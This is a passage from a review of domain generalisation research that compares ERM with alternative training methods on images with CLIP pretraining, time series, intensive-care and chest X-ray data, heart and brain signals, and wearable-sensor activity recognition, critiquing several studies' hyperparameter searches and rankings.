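| MIRO with MPA | 77.7% | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Upper bound | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

ERM does worse than the CLIP network it started from. Ordinary fine-tuning evidently damages CLIP's features, and the best methods all limit this damage. MIRO keeps the features close to the originals, MPA averages the weights along the training run, and CLIPood averages them with the original CLIP weights and also uses CLIP's text encoder. CORAL, the only method in the study that aligns features across domains, scores lower than ERM in every column.

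When methods start from the same pretrained network, their scores differ by 13.1 points over all images, about as much as the 13.3 points that ERM++ gained from a change of pretrained weights. Better methods and better pretrained networks have therefore both raised scores, but the better methods succeed largely by preserving what the network learned in pretraining.

Some of ERM's deficit may come from its settings. Teterwak and colleagues used each method's published hyperparameters without a new search. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) sets a learning rate of 0.000001 for CLIP networks, a hundredth of its rate for ResNets. DomainBed's standard search for ERM never goes below 0.00001. With a lower learning rate, ERM might keep more of CLIP's features and could be a stronger baseline than the table suggests.

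The ranking changes slightly on poorly covered images. MIRO beats MPA by 1.9 points on well-covered images but trails it by 0.6 on poorly covered ones, where CLIPood's lead over the older combination of MIRO and MPA also disappears. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit pretraining rather than learn new features from the training domains.

That conclusion holds better for some datasets than for others. The upper bound is lower for the second group, so its images are harder for any model. CLIPood averages 18.7 points below the upper bound on that group, but 12.7 of those points come from Terra Incognita, where it scores 19.9% and the upper bound is 83.2%. On the other four datasets the average gap is 7.6 points, and on OfficeHome CLIPood is ahead. The failure to learn from the training domains is severe on Terra Incognita's camera-trap images, substantial on DomainNet,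 and modest or absent elsewhere.

### If practitioners will use pretrained networks anyway

Pretraining on sketches is an advantage if the classifier will be used on sketches, so someone who needs a working classifier has no reason to avoid a strong network that was pretrained on them. Yu accepts this and recommends the strongest available weights for anyone whose aim is accuracy. For comparing how well methods generalise from their training domains, Yu recommends weights whose pretraining data overlaps less with the test domains.

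The reply is sound, but it makes the usual benchmark average less useful. Where pretraining covers the test domain well, a practitioner can often use zero-shot CLIP and gain little from a domain generalisation method. On well-covered PACS images, zero-shot CLIP scores 98.5%, higher than any fine-tuned method in the study. The choice of method matters most on data that pretraining covers poorly, and Teterwak and colleagues argue that such specialised data will always exist, however much foundation models improve.

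The evidence favours weight averaging. MPA improves on ERM by 6.0 points on poorly covered images, and SWAD comes first in all of Yu's rankings, including the one without pretraining. Adding MIRO to MPA brings a further 4.2 points when the starting network is CLIP. The case for aligning domains is weaker and depends on the network. CORAL beats ERM by 2.1 points with MoCo-v2 weights and by almost nothing with MoCo-v3, and it trails ERM by 1.2 points on the images that CLIP covers poorly.

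Even the best of these methods can leave a model too inaccurate to use. On the poorly covered images of Terra Incognita, zero-shot CLIP scores 4.5%, ERM 16.5% and MIRO with MPA 24.9%. A model also trained on labelled images from the test location would score 83.2%, so a team with a new camera trap would probably gain far more accuracy by labelling some of its pictures than by changing its training method.

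## Does the result carry over to time series and medical signals?

The result largely carries over. In the closest counterpart to DomainBed for time series, ERM has the second-highest average of nine methods, about a point behind the leader. IRM and VREx fall much further behind ERM than they do on images. Specialised methods gain more over ERM on some intensive-care records, but only after researchers added a very strong spurious feature to the data.

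### What a testbed has to decide for time series

Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *WOODS*, adapted DomainBed's procedure to ten time-series datasets, three synthetic and seven real. They kept the random search over 20 settings and the three repeats, but had to settle several questions that do not arise with photographs.

Time series can be divided into domains by source or by time. A source domain contains whole series from one person, device or laboratory, while a time domain is a period within a series. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues give the example of a smart watch that monitors health. Wrists differ in size and hair, so each wearer can be a source domain. Heart rate also falls at night, so each part of the day can be a time domain. A model that relies on the time of day might raise a false alarm when the wearer works a night shift.

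The risk also needs a new definition, because one series can have many labels, such as an emotion for every remark in a conversation. Let $S_p^d$ be the labelled time steps of a series that belong to domain $d$, and let $n^d$ be the number of series with steps in that domain. The risk is

$$R^d(f)=\frac{1}{n^d}\sum_{(\mathbf X,\mathbf Y)}\frac{1}{|S_p^d|}\sum_{t\in S_p^d}\ell\left(f(X_{1:t}),Y_t\right)$$

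To predict the label at time $t$, the model receives only the input up to that time, $X_{1:t}$. The inner sum averages the loss over the labelled steps of one series, and the outer sum averages over series. With source domains, all steps of a series count towards the same domain, whereas a single series can contribute to several time domains.

Under this definition, a series with many labels has the same weight as one with few. Suppose one conversation has two labelled remarks with losses of 0 and 1, and another has eight with an average loss of 0.25. The formula gives a risk of $(0.5+0.25)/2=0.375$, whereas pooling all ten remarks would give 0.3. IRM, VREx and GroupDRO then use these risks as they would use the risks for images.

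Some methods do not suit every task. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues left five of their eight alternatives to ERM out of the forecasting comparison because adapting them would have meant changing them too much. The five include IRM and spectral decoupling (SD), which penalises large raw class scores. A forecast of electricity demand has no class scores, and applying the same penalty to the forecast itself would push it towards zero.

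Time series also had no common backbone like DomainBed's ResNet-50, because no large pretrained models for time series existed in 2022. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues therefore chose a network for each dataset, such as a convolutional network designed for brain recordings or a transformer for electricity demand. The sign-language videos are a partial exception, since a frozen ImageNet ResNet-50 processes each frame before a recurrent network combines them. All methods use the same network within a dataset, so the comparison between methods is fair, but differences between datasets reflect both the data and the network.

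### Nine methods on real recordings

Five of the real datasets test classification in an unseen source domain. The last two columns give ERM's accuracy when the test domain is part of the training data and when it is not.

| Dataset | Task | Domains | Test domain included | Test domain unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | Sleep stage | Five recording machines | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| SEDFx | Sleep stage | Four age groups | 72.5% | 67.3% |
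| PCL | Imagined hand movement, from brain signals | Three research groups | 73.6% | 64.3% |
| LSA64 | Signed word, from video | Five pairs of signers | 86.6% | 53.4% |
| HHAR | Physical activity, from phones and watches | Five device models | 93.4% | 84.4% |

ERM loses 13.8 points on average when the domain is unseen, which leaves room for a better method. Some of the loss comes from differences other than the one that defines the domains. On CAP, ERM scores 40.1% on machine C when that machine is held out, compared with 62.0% to 73.1% on the others. The five people recorded on machine C were 73 years old on average, compared with averages of 26 to 37 for the other machines. The low score may have as much to do with age as with equipment.

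These are the averages over the five datasets:

| Method | Training-domain validation | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|
| IB-ERM | 67.6% | 69.2% |
| ERM | 66.4% | 68.3% |
| SD | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| CondCAD | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| CAD | 65.6% | 67.7% |
| GroupDRO | 64.5% | 66.4% |
| IRM | 62.6% | 63.2% |
| Transfer | 62.0% | 63.5% |
| VREx | 59.6% | 60.6% |

This oracle takes each network at the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy on the training domains, whereas DomainBed's oracle takes it at the end of training.

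IB-ERM (information bottleneck ERM) adds a penalty on how much the features vary within each training domain. It beats ERM by 3.9 points on LSA64 and 2.2 on SEDFx, is almost level on CAP and PCL, and loses by 0.9 on HHAR. If the printed errors are independent standard errors, its average lead of 1.1 points has a standard error of about 0.34 and, with three repeats, a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.1 points. This lead is much like CORAL's over ERM in DomainBed and calls for the same caution.

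The two strongest alternatives to ERM, IB-ERM and SD, work more like ordinary regularisation, because their penalties do not compare one domain with another. IB-ERM's penalty measures variation inside each domain, and SD's ignores domain labels. On images too, the most reliable improvements came from changes that do not compare domains, such as weight averaging.

VREx has the lowest average. Its worst result is on CAP, where it scores 48.6% to ERM's 62.8%. Krueger and colleagues had warned that its variance penalty can do harm when one domain is harder than the rest, as machine C is in CAP. Even when ERM trains on all five machines, its accuracy is 63.4% on machine C and 77% to 79% on the others. VREx trails ERM by an average of 16 points when machine C is among the training domains, and by 6 when machine C is the test domain.

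This cannot be the whole explanation. ERM's accuracy is already so low on machine C that VREx has less accuracy to lose there. VREx also loses 11 points on SEDFx, where the age groups are much closer in difficulty. Better model selection would not have solved the problem, since oracle selection raises VREx on CAP only to 49.3%. VREx would behave like ERM with a weak enough penalty, so the searches probably included few penalties that weak.

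Gagnon-Audet and colleagues tested none of the four methods that had higher averages than ERM in DomainBed (CORAL, SagNet, Mixup and MLDG). Their results support the finding that ERM is hard to beat, but they cannot show whether those four methods also do well on time series.

### Spurious signals in frequency and time

The synthetic datasets repeat the Coloured MNIST experiment with signals and video. In Spurious-Fourier, each half-second signal combines a low frequency of 2 or 4 Hz with a high frequency of 7 or 9 Hz. The high frequency stands in for the digit's shape and predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. The low frequency stands in for colour, and its link to the label reverses in the test domain.

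The other two datasets contain videos of four coloured digits. For every digit after the first, the model must predict whether the sum of that digit and the previous one is odd or even. In one version, how strongly colour is linked to the label varies from video to video, so the domains are source domains. In the other, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time for the second digit, 80% for the third and 10% for the fourth, so each position is a time domain.

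Under training-domain validation, every method scores between 9% and 11% on all three datasets. This matches DomainBed's results on the reversed domain of Coloured MNIST, the only kind of test domain Gagnon-Audet and colleagues use here.

| Method, with oracle selection | Spurious-Fourier | Video, source domains | Video, time domains | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 12.1% | 30.3% | 28.6% | 23.7% |
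| IB-ERM | 18.6% | 28.1% | 33.7% | 26.8% |
| IRM | 58.8% | 52.7% | 50.6% | 54.1% |
| VREx | 63.7% | 49.7% | 50.6% | 54.7% |

Oracle selection thus raises the scores of IRM and VREx by more than 40 points and puts them far ahead of ERM, much as it did on Coloured MNIST. But a network that always gives the same answer would score about 50%, and neither method does much better than that on the videos. Spurious-Fourier is the only dataset with good evidence that they learned the stable feature, and even there they score well below the 75% maximum. The methods that do best with an oracle here are among the worst on the real recordings.

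With time domains, unlike source domains, a recurrent network can also tell which position it has reached, so it can learn to reverse the colour rule at the fourth digit. ERM trained on all three digit positions therefore reaches about 90% accuracy there, although reading the digits correctly gives only 75%. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues use this accuracy to calculate a gap of 79 points between familiar and unseen time domains, but a model that ignored colour could close at most 65 of them.

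The two real datasets with time domains are a milder test. In one, the task is to forecast the next day's electricity demand in five Australian states, with the twelve months and public holidays as domains. In the other, it is to identify the emotion behind each remark in acted conversations, with eleven kinds of emotional change as domains. Models are trained on every domain and scored on their worst one, so neither dataset measures performance in an unseen period.

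GroupDRO was designed for this situation, where the test data come from the training domains, but it still does not clearly help. When the selection rule is also based on worst-domain performance, GroupDRO's electricity error is 424, compared with 404 for ERM and 391 for IB-ERM. On emotions, GroupDRO scores 58.8% and ERM 56.3%, but this 2.5-point gap is smaller than the 2.8-point uncertainty in ERM's score.

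### Intensive-care records with planted shifts

Zhang and colleagues had already applied DomainBed to medical data in 2021. They compared ERM with seven alternatives, including CORAL and MLDG, trying ten random settings for each method and repeating the whole search five times. One task was to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The records covered 30,680 patients, of whom 11.5% died. The training domains were three regions of the United States, and the test domain was the South.

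Zhang and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing gives 0.5. ERM, trained without any data from the South, reached 0.879 there, compared with 0.852 for a model trained only on southern patients. The South was therefore hardly a new domain, and they draw no conclusion about the methods from this result.

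A second task used chest X-rays, with training images from two American collections and test images from a hospital outside the United States. The shift was real here, since ERM averaged 0.862 over eight diagnoses, compared with 0.894 for a model trained at the test hospital. No alternative beat ERM. When the task was to detect only pneumonia, CORAL reached 0.756 and ERM 0.718, but this lead is uncertain because ERM's results varied so much between repeats (a standard deviation of 0.053).

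Zhang and colleagues altered the intensive-care records to create shifts of known strength. In one set of experiments, they gave the model a copy of the outcome with a fraction of its entries flipped. With 10% flipped, the copy is right 90% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.90 on its own. In the South they always flipped 90%, so a model that relied on the copy would do very badly there.

In the other set they shifted each patient's admission weight by random noise that depended on the outcome. The noise has a mean of $\lambda$ for patients who died and $-\lambda$ for those who survived, with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the South $\lambda$ is −1. If the standardised weight follows a normal distribution and is otherwise unrelated to death, the altered weight alone has an AUROC of

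$$\Phi\left(\frac{2\lambda}{\sqrt{2\,(1+0.5^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This comes to 0.90 for $\lambda=1$ and 0.99 for $\lambda=2$.

The table gives the results under training-domain validation. The second column is the AUROC of the altered feature alone in the middle one of the three training regions. (For the spread of $\lambda$ between regions, the paper's text and its results table disagree, and these figures follow the table.)

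| Altered feature in the training regions | Feature alone | ERM | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied outcome, 0% to 20% flipped | 0.90 | 0.305 | 0.400 (IGA) |
| Copied outcome, 20% to 40% flipped | 0.70 | 0.694 | 0.726 (IGA) |
| Copied outcome, 40% to 60% flipped | 0.50 | 0.865 | 0.872 (CORAL) |
| Shifted weight, $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.388 | 0.440 (CORAL) |
| Shifted weight, $\lambda$ from 0 to 2 | 0.90 | 0.556 | 0.655 (RVP) |
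| Shifted weight, $\lambda$ from 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.99 | 0.209 | 0.234 (CORAL) |
| Shifted weight, $\lambda$ from 1 to 3 | 0.99 | 0.244 | 0.281 (MLDG) |

IGA aligns the gradients from different domains, and RVP is Xie and colleagues' variant of VREx. The two largest gains over ERM are about 0.10. Both occur when the planted feature alone predicts death about as well as all the genuine features together. With those genuine features, ERM reaches an AUROC of 0.879 on the unaltered records. When the planted feature is weaker, with an AUROC of 0.70, the best gain is 0.032.

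Even the methods with large gains perform poorly. IGA's score of 0.400 is worse than chance. RVP's 0.655 is the only clear improvement that also beats chance, and it depends on unusually varied training data, including one region where the weight has no link to the outcome. ERM's score also rises with this variety, from 0.388 to 0.556, which is a larger gain than any alternative method adds.

The selection rule had an even larger effect. Zhang and colleagues also chose settings using a separate validation domain of hospitals with no recorded region, where the planted feature had no link to the outcome. With the strongest version of the copied outcome, this raised ERM's score from 0.305 to 0.678, and the best alternative, IRM, reached 0.733. Most of the improvement came from the helpful validation domain. The researchers had designed that domain to lie between the training and test data, and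 a real hospital could not count on finding one.

A strong spurious link does not guarantee a gain over ERM. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues discarded patients so that 60% to 80% of men but only 5% to 15% of women died in the training regions. In the South, 10% of men and 50% of women died. When the model did not receive the patient's gender, ERM scored 0.766 and the best alternative 0.782. When it did, ERM fell to 0.652 and the best alternatives scored 0.657. No method both improved accuracy and treated men and women more equally.

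### When every method gets the same fixed settings

Ballas and Diou (2023), in *Towards Domain Generalization for ECG and EEG Classification*, built a shared benchmark called BioDG for heart and brain recordings. They standardised the data and the splits but did not run a hyperparameter search. On each task, all methods used the same learning rate, batch size and training length. They took the remaining hyperparameters from the methods' original papers, which had mostly used images.

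The heart task has 37,749 ten-second recordings with 24 possible diagnoses. Models train on recordings from a Chinese and a German source and are tested on recordings from Russia and the American state of Georgia. For each diagnosis, the F1 score combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it identifies. The brain task is to recognise whether people in China, France or Germany were watching a negative, neutral or positive film clip, with each country held out for testing in turn.

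Ballas and Diou also proposed a network that takes features from several layers instead of only the last, compresses them and passes them all to the classifier. It doesn't use domain labels. The table shows results in unseen domains. The heart scores are averages of the scores for the individual diagnoses, because the printed averages seem to be swapped between the two networks.

| Method | Heart, ResNet-18 (F1) | Heart, smaller network (F1) | Brain (accuracy) |
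|---|---|---|---|
| New multi-layer network | 22.8 | 22.7 | 59.0% |
| MMD | 20.3 | 11.2 | 55.3% |
| CORAL | 19.8 | 12.8 | 55.1% |
| ERM | 19.5 | 14.0 | 54.7% |
| RSC | 9.3 | 7.4 | 52.3% |
| IRM | 4.6 | 4.6 | 54.8% |

IRM's scores on the heart recordings are suspicious. On the familiar sources, its F1 score for each diagnosis is the same to two decimal places with both networks, and it scores zero on 19 of the 24 diagnoses. Two different networks would be unlikely to match this closely if they had learned from the signals, so each probably assigned the same set of diagnoses to every recording. A penalty weight chosen for images could easily cause this, and a search might have found a better one.

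The low score is therefore weak evidence about whether IRM's idea suits heart recordings, but it does show that IRM's published settings do not transfer. The order of the stronger methods also changes with the network. CORAL is 0.3 points ahead of ERM with the ResNet-18 and 1.2 points behind with the smaller network, although the data and training settings are the same.

The new network had an advantage because Ballas and Diou tried different numbers and positions of the extra connections and kept those that worked best for each task. They do not report which data they used to choose. The design also increases the number of parameters from 3.9 to 5.2 million with the ResNet-18 and from 2.0 to 4.4 million on the brain task. Its lead may be real, particularly the 8.7 points over ERM on heart recordings with the smaller network, but without a similar search for the other methods, we can't tell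 how much of it comes from the design.

Ballas and Diou describe CORAL, MMD and IRM as methods that do not need labels showing which domain each example came from, but all three normally work by comparing training domains. If the methods ran without those labels, they had no domains to compare.

### Rescaling the signal

Machines can amplify some frequencies more than others, so recordings of the same activity can have different spectra. Li, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Time Series Domain Generalization via Structure-Stratified Calibration*, try to remove this difference directly. They argue that CORAL and similar methods align all the recordings at once, even those with spectra too different to match sensibly.

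Their method has four steps:

1. Train a first network with ERM and compute the power spectrum of its early features for every training example, which shows how much energy they have at each frequency.
2. Sort the spectra into $K$ clusters.
3. Compute a reference spectrum for each cluster by averaging the amplitudes of its $N_k$ members and squaring the result.
4. Train a new network in which each example's features are first rescaled to match the nearest reference.

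With $P_i$ for the power spectrum of example $i$ and $\epsilon$ for a small constant that prevents division by zero, the reference spectrum and the scaling factor are

$$\bar P_k=\left(\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i=1}^{N_k}\sqrt{P_i+\epsilon}\right)^2,\qquad M=\sqrt{\frac{\bar P_k}{P+\epsilon}}$$

Multiplying the amplitude at each frequency by $M$ gives the example the same power there as the reference. The timing of the waves, or phase, does not change. A new recording goes through the same steps, so the method needs no other data from the test domain. The clusters matter because sleep stages differ in their spectra. Deep sleep, for example, has strong slow waves, and rescaling every recording to a single spectrum could remove some of that information.

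Li and colleagues tested the method on 19 public datasets, treating each dataset as a domain. For sleep they held out each of five datasets in turn, then also tested on six others that they never used for training. These are the average F1 scores:

| Method | Sleep, five held out in turn | Sleep, six other datasets | Heart rhythm | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.8 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 82.8 |
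| IRM | 56.5 | 66.7 | 72.2 | 91.8 |
| CORAL | 59.6 | 71.3 | 72.7 | 89.3 |
| MMD | 62.8 | 71.2 | 65.4 | 83.5 |
| Calibration within clusters | 69.4 | 75.1 | 81.3 | 94.4 |

The new method leads ordinary training by between 4.9 and 11.6 points, far more than any method's lead in DomainBed or WOODS. CORAL, DomainBed's top scorer, stays within about a point of ordinary training on sleep and heart signals, so there is still no sign that it has an advantage on medical recordings. IRM does worse than ordinary training on sleep and heart rhythms but beats it by nine points on activity recognition, so a ranking from one kind of signal evidently need not hold for another.

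A simpler version of the method, with one reference spectrum for all recordings, raises the score on the five held-out sleep datasets from 59.8 to 66.4, about two thirds of the full gain. Li and colleagues warn that this kind of uniform rescaling can make results worse, but it lowers the score on only one of the six other sleep datasets. On those six, it adds only 0.9 of the 4.9 points gained, so the clusters contribute most of the improvement there. The exact number of clusters matters little, since five clusters score 69.7 on the held-out datasets and 74.3 on the others, close to the results with eight.

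The size of the lead over CORAL, MMD and IRM is less certain. Li and colleagues describe a single training set-up (a learning rate of 0.001, batches of 128 and 200 epochs) and no search over the penalty weights of these methods, but they used validation data from the training domains to choose the number of clusters for their own method. A DomainBed-style search over all the methods would show how much of the lead remains. The gain over ordinary training is more convincing, because the tests that vary the reference spectrum keep the network and training settings the same.

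### Pretrained forecasters and familiar data

Large pretrained models for time series have appeared since Gagnon-Audet and colleagues built WOODS, and they raise the same question as CLIP does for images. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, September 2026) compared six pretrained forecasters with four classical methods and three models trained separately on each dataset. All the test observations date from 2026, after the release of every pretrained model, so none of the models could have memorised them.

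They measure error relative to a simple forecast that repeats the last season's values. The table shows how much lower the best pretrained model's error is than the errors of the best classical method and the best model trained on the dataset.

| Data | Reduction against classical | Reduction against trained |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 28% | 11% |
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 26% | 21% |
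| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 17% | 21% |
| Air quality, hourly | 13% | 1% |
| Weather, hourly | 12% | 5% |
| Electricity, hourly | −11% | 6% |

The pretrained models do best on the first five rows. On electricity, a classical method called Theta comes first, but with only 46 series, its lead over the pretrained models is not clear. On a seventh group, exchange rates, no two of the 13 methods differed significantly.

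The largest gains are on Wikipedia page views, which also make up most of the pretraining data for one of the models, Google's TimesFM. Moghadasi and Ghaderi first checked whether properties of the series could explain the gains, but neither the strength of the seasonal pattern nor irregularity matched them. They then compared the TimesFM models with Amazon's Chronos models on the same series, so that differences in difficulty would cancel out. On average, the TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better than the Chronos models on Wikipedia but only 0.09 places better elsewhere. They conclude that using a later test period prevents memorisation, but the test data can still be of a kind the model saw in pretraining.

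The effect is small, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi call it an association that rests on one pretraining collection. Their scores show that it explains little of the Wikipedia gain. On weekly page views, Chronos-2 reduces the error by 26% compared with the best classical method, almost as much as the best TimesFM model, which reduces it by 28%. On monthly page views, Chronos-2 has the lowest error. Either most of the gain does not come from TimesFM's exposure to Wikipedia data, or Chronos-2 was also trained on similar data.

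The study does not compare domain generalisation methods, so it does not show whether IB-ERM or CORAL would still match ERM if all three started from a pretrained forecaster. It does suggest that holding out the most recent year would not be enough to test this if the model had already learned from earlier years of the same kind of data. Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend holding out whole kinds of data that are absent from the pretraining collection, but this is currently difficult because several developers only summarise what their collections contain.

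## Which methods lead on wearable-sensor data?

No method leads consistently. Two studies from 2026 together trained almost 500,000 networks to recognise activities such as walking and climbing stairs from body-worn sensors and smartphones. In one, the method that ranks first with a convolutional network ranks 14th with a transformer. In the other, no alternative training objective is significantly better than ERM overall.

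### How sensor data shift

Most phones contain an accelerometer, which measures acceleration, and a gyroscope, which measures rotation. In human activity recognition, researchers cut the recordings into short windows and train a model to name the activity in each one. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *HAROOD*, use six public datasets to test four kinds of shift:

| Shift | Domains | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
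| Person | Separate groups of people | DSADS, USC-HAD, UCI-HAR, PAMAP2, EMG, WESAD |
| Position | Torso, two arms, two legs | DSADS |
| Dataset | Four datasets with six activities in common | DSADS, USC-HAD, UCI-HAR, PAMAP2 |
| Time | Four consecutive quarters of the recordings | PAMAP2, EMG, WESAD |

This gives eleven tasks. Two of the datasets cover activity only in a loose sense, since EMG contains muscle signals from hand gestures and WESAD contains signals from people who were calm, stressed or amused.

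Datasets also differ in ways unrelated to how people move. Some record acceleration in metres per second squared and others in multiples of gravity, and sampling rates range from 20 to 100 readings a second. A model could fail on a new dataset only because the units changed. Napoli, Duarte and colleagues (2024) removed these differences to build DAGHAR, the benchmark presented in *A benchmark for domain adaptation and generalization in smartphone-based human activity recognition*. They converted the units, resampled everything to 20 readings a second, filtered out gravity, cut the recordings into three-second windows and gave the activities common labels.

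They also found errors in the published data. Fewer than half the samples in one dataset, WISDM, had the advertised sampling rate. They rejected another, CHARM, because its gyroscope readings were delayed and noisy copies of its accelerometer readings.

### Why splitting by person matters

A random split puts windows from the same person in both the training and the test data, so a model can score well by learning how that person walks. Overlapping windows make this worse. If each window shares half its readings with the one before and half with the one after, and a researcher randomly assigns 80% of the windows to training, a test window has a $1-0.2^2=96\%$ chance of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training data.

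DAGHAR avoids both problems because its windows do not overlap and each person's data go entirely into training, validation or testing. Napoli and colleagues compared accuracy on new people from a dataset seen in training with accuracy on new people from an unseen dataset. All the models used ordinary training. The last column is an average over six domains, each held out in turn.

| Model and input | Familiar dataset | Unseen dataset |
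|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional CNN, raw readings | 83.1% | 72.2% |
| CNN-PFF, raw readings | 84.4% | 65.4% |
| CNN-PFF, frequencies | 83.8% | 74.4% |
| ConvNet, raw readings | 83.3% | 60.3% |
| ConvNet, frequencies | 87.6% | 77.1% |

Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, cite DAGHAR as evidence that conventional random splits overstate how well models generalise. The figures above show that even a test on new people can overstate accuracy on unseen datasets by 9 to 23 points. Such a test can also favour the wrong model. On raw readings, CNN-PFF leads the one-dimensional CNN by 1.3 points on familiar datasets but trails it by 6.8 on unseen ones.

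The form of the input also makes a large difference. All fifteen models that Napoli and colleagues tested did better on unseen datasets, by 1.7 to 23.1 points, when they received the frequencies in each window instead of the raw readings. A frequency spectrum is largely unaffected by when a step begins, which may explain part of the improvement.

### Sixteen methods on two backbones

HAROOD compares sixteen methods with a small CNN and a transformer. For every held-out domain, Lu and colleagues tried 20 settings per method and repeated each three times, training 88,320 networks in total. The methods include ERM, eight of DomainBed's original alternatives to it, later methods from image research, and two methods designed for activity recognition. Of these two, LAG aligns local and global features across the training domains, and DDLearn creates extra training data for cases where labelled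 recordings are scarce.

The overall ranking is based on the sum of each method's ranks across all tasks. ERM++, a stronger ERM recipe designed for images, ranks first with the CNN but 14th with the transformer. LAG rises from 12th with the CNN to third with the transformer. ANDMask, which updates the network mainly in directions on which the training domains agree, rises from 14th to the top three. DDLearn ranks 15th with both.

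ERM ranks 11th with the CNN under training-domain validation and 8th under oracle selection. Yet it has the highest accuracy of the sixteen methods when the sensor moves to a new position, which is one of the hardest tasks. This result has little effect on the overall ranking because position accounts for only one task in eleven.

Lu and Wang helped to develop both LAG and DDLearn, so they had no obvious reason to make either method look weak. They write that both do worse than in their original papers, perhaps because the methods were changed to fit the common code.

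The choice of backbone can matter as much as the choice of method. The best transformer beats the best CNN by four points on DSADS, where the domains are people, but the best CNN does better on WESAD, where the domains are periods of time.

### How large are the gaps behind the ranks?

Ranks don't show how large the differences between methods are. The table below gives some of the scores Lu and colleagues published for several extra tests with CNNs. The EMG columns show accuracy, and the DSADS column shows F1 scores, which Lu and colleagues found led to similar conclusions.

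| Method | EMG, standard window | EMG, small CNN | EMG, large CNN | DSADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 79.0% | 77.5% | 76.0% | 82.5 |
| Fishr | 76.3% | 74.9% | 76.0% | 80.9 |
| CORAL | 74.7% | 70.5% | 72.6% | 84.3 |
| LAG | 73.0% | – | – | 84.0 |
| ERM | 72.8% | 66.2% | 71.7% | 80.1 |
| ERM++ | 69.4% | 62.8% | 67.9% | 82.8 |
| VREx | 65.2% | 71.1% | 61.6% | 81.6 |
| DDLearn | 51.9% | 45.3% | 69.6% | 77.9 |
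| MLDG | 24.1% | 28.1% | 28.9% | 31.9 |

On DSADS, ERM ranks 14th of 16 methods but is only 4.3 points behind CORAL, the leader. The methods in third to tenth place are within 1.4 points of each other, so small changes in score could easily reorder them.

EMG provides the best evidence for a specialised method. Fish, which encourages similar network updates across the training domains, beats ERM with all three window lengths and all three sizes of CNN. Its lead ranges from 2.4 to 11.3 points. Of the three network sizes, the largest gives the smallest lead. This is only one dataset, but Fish, Fishr and CORAL are among the methods Lu and colleagues recommend to users who are unsure which to choose.

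Lu and colleagues write that ERM++ dominates the cross-time tasks with a CNN, but it trails ERM in all six of these EMG tests, by 0.9 to 10.7 points. EMG may be an exception among the three cross-time datasets, or these extra tests may have used different settings from the main comparison. Either way, ERM++'s first place overall does not mean that it reliably improves on ERM.

### Has MLDG failed, or has the search?

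MLDG scores between 21% and 29% in all six EMG tests, where random guessing among the six gestures would give about 17%. In DomainBed, MLDG was slightly ahead of ERM. Its objective also approaches ERM's when the weight on the rehearsed test is small, so a working version with suitable settings should not be nearly 50 points behind ERM.

Lu and colleagues suggest that their limited search missed good settings for the CNN. As in DomainBed, giving every method the same number of trials favours those with little to tune. ERM's 20 settings, for example, cover every combination of five learning rates and four batch sizes.

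A bug in the code could also explain the score. The CNN's batch-normalisation layers keep running averages for use at test time, while the transformer's normalisation does not. MLDG code often takes its trial steps on a copy of the network. If the averages were updated only in the copy, the trained CNN would perform badly at test time and the transformer would be unaffected. DomainBed would not have had this problem because its ResNets freeze their batch-normalisation layers. Either explanation makes the score poor evidence about the idea behind MLDG.

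When Lu and colleagues replaced the CNN with a recurrent network on EMG, no method scored above 30%, and ERM fell to 26.3% with one design and 19.1% with another. These networks probably failed to train, so their scores don't show which method generalises best. A test of the language model GPT-OSS-120b was also uninformative. Given raw readings from USC-HAD, it identified the right activity about 5.5% of the time, worse than guessing among twelve activities.

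### Changing more than the training objective

Most comparisons of domain generalisation methods vary only the training objective. Napoli and Borin also varied the network's starting weights and its architecture, using smartphone data prepared in the same way as DAGHAR. They crossed four sets of choices:

- thirteen objectives, including ERM, ERM++, CORAL, VREx, Fish and LAG
- five initialisations, one random and four from self-supervised pretraining, which learns from recordings without using their labels
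- four architectural configurations, one of which leaves the network unchanged
- four backbones, called CNN-PFF, ResNet-SE-5, TS2Vec and IMU-Transformer

This gives $13\times5\times4=260$ combinations for each backbone. Napoli and Borin tested them on six held-out datasets and four held-out phone positions (shin, thigh, waist and upper arm), with several hyperparameter settings and three seeds, for a total of 410,400 runs.

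Unseen phone positions were a harder test than unseen datasets. Plain ERM, with random starting weights and an unchanged network, averages 67.7% on unseen datasets and 47.5% on unseen positions. A simple classifier could also tell two positions apart about 96% of the time, even with the same people and phones, compared with about 89% for two datasets with similar phone positions.

No objective significantly beats ERM on average in either test. The best result across datasets is ERM++'s gain of 0.8 points, which is not significant. Several objectives do significantly worse than ERM. Napoli and Borin tried only two settings for ERM, one for each learning rate, and up to ten for most of the other objectives, which put ERM at a disadvantage. A larger search would be more likely to raise ERM's score than to lower it.

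Averaged over all of each method's settings, VREx is 7.0 points below ERM across datasets, and LAG is 2.1 points below even though it was designed for sensors. VREx also had the lowest average in WOODS.

Pretraining helps in some cases. The best version, TF-C, trains the network to give matching features to a recording and its frequency spectrum. Using only the training domains, it adds 1.9 points across positions but has little effect across datasets. Pretraining on hundreds of millions of web images improves ERM++ far more in image classification, though TF-C has much less data to learn from.

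### What Dynamic Domain Generalization adds

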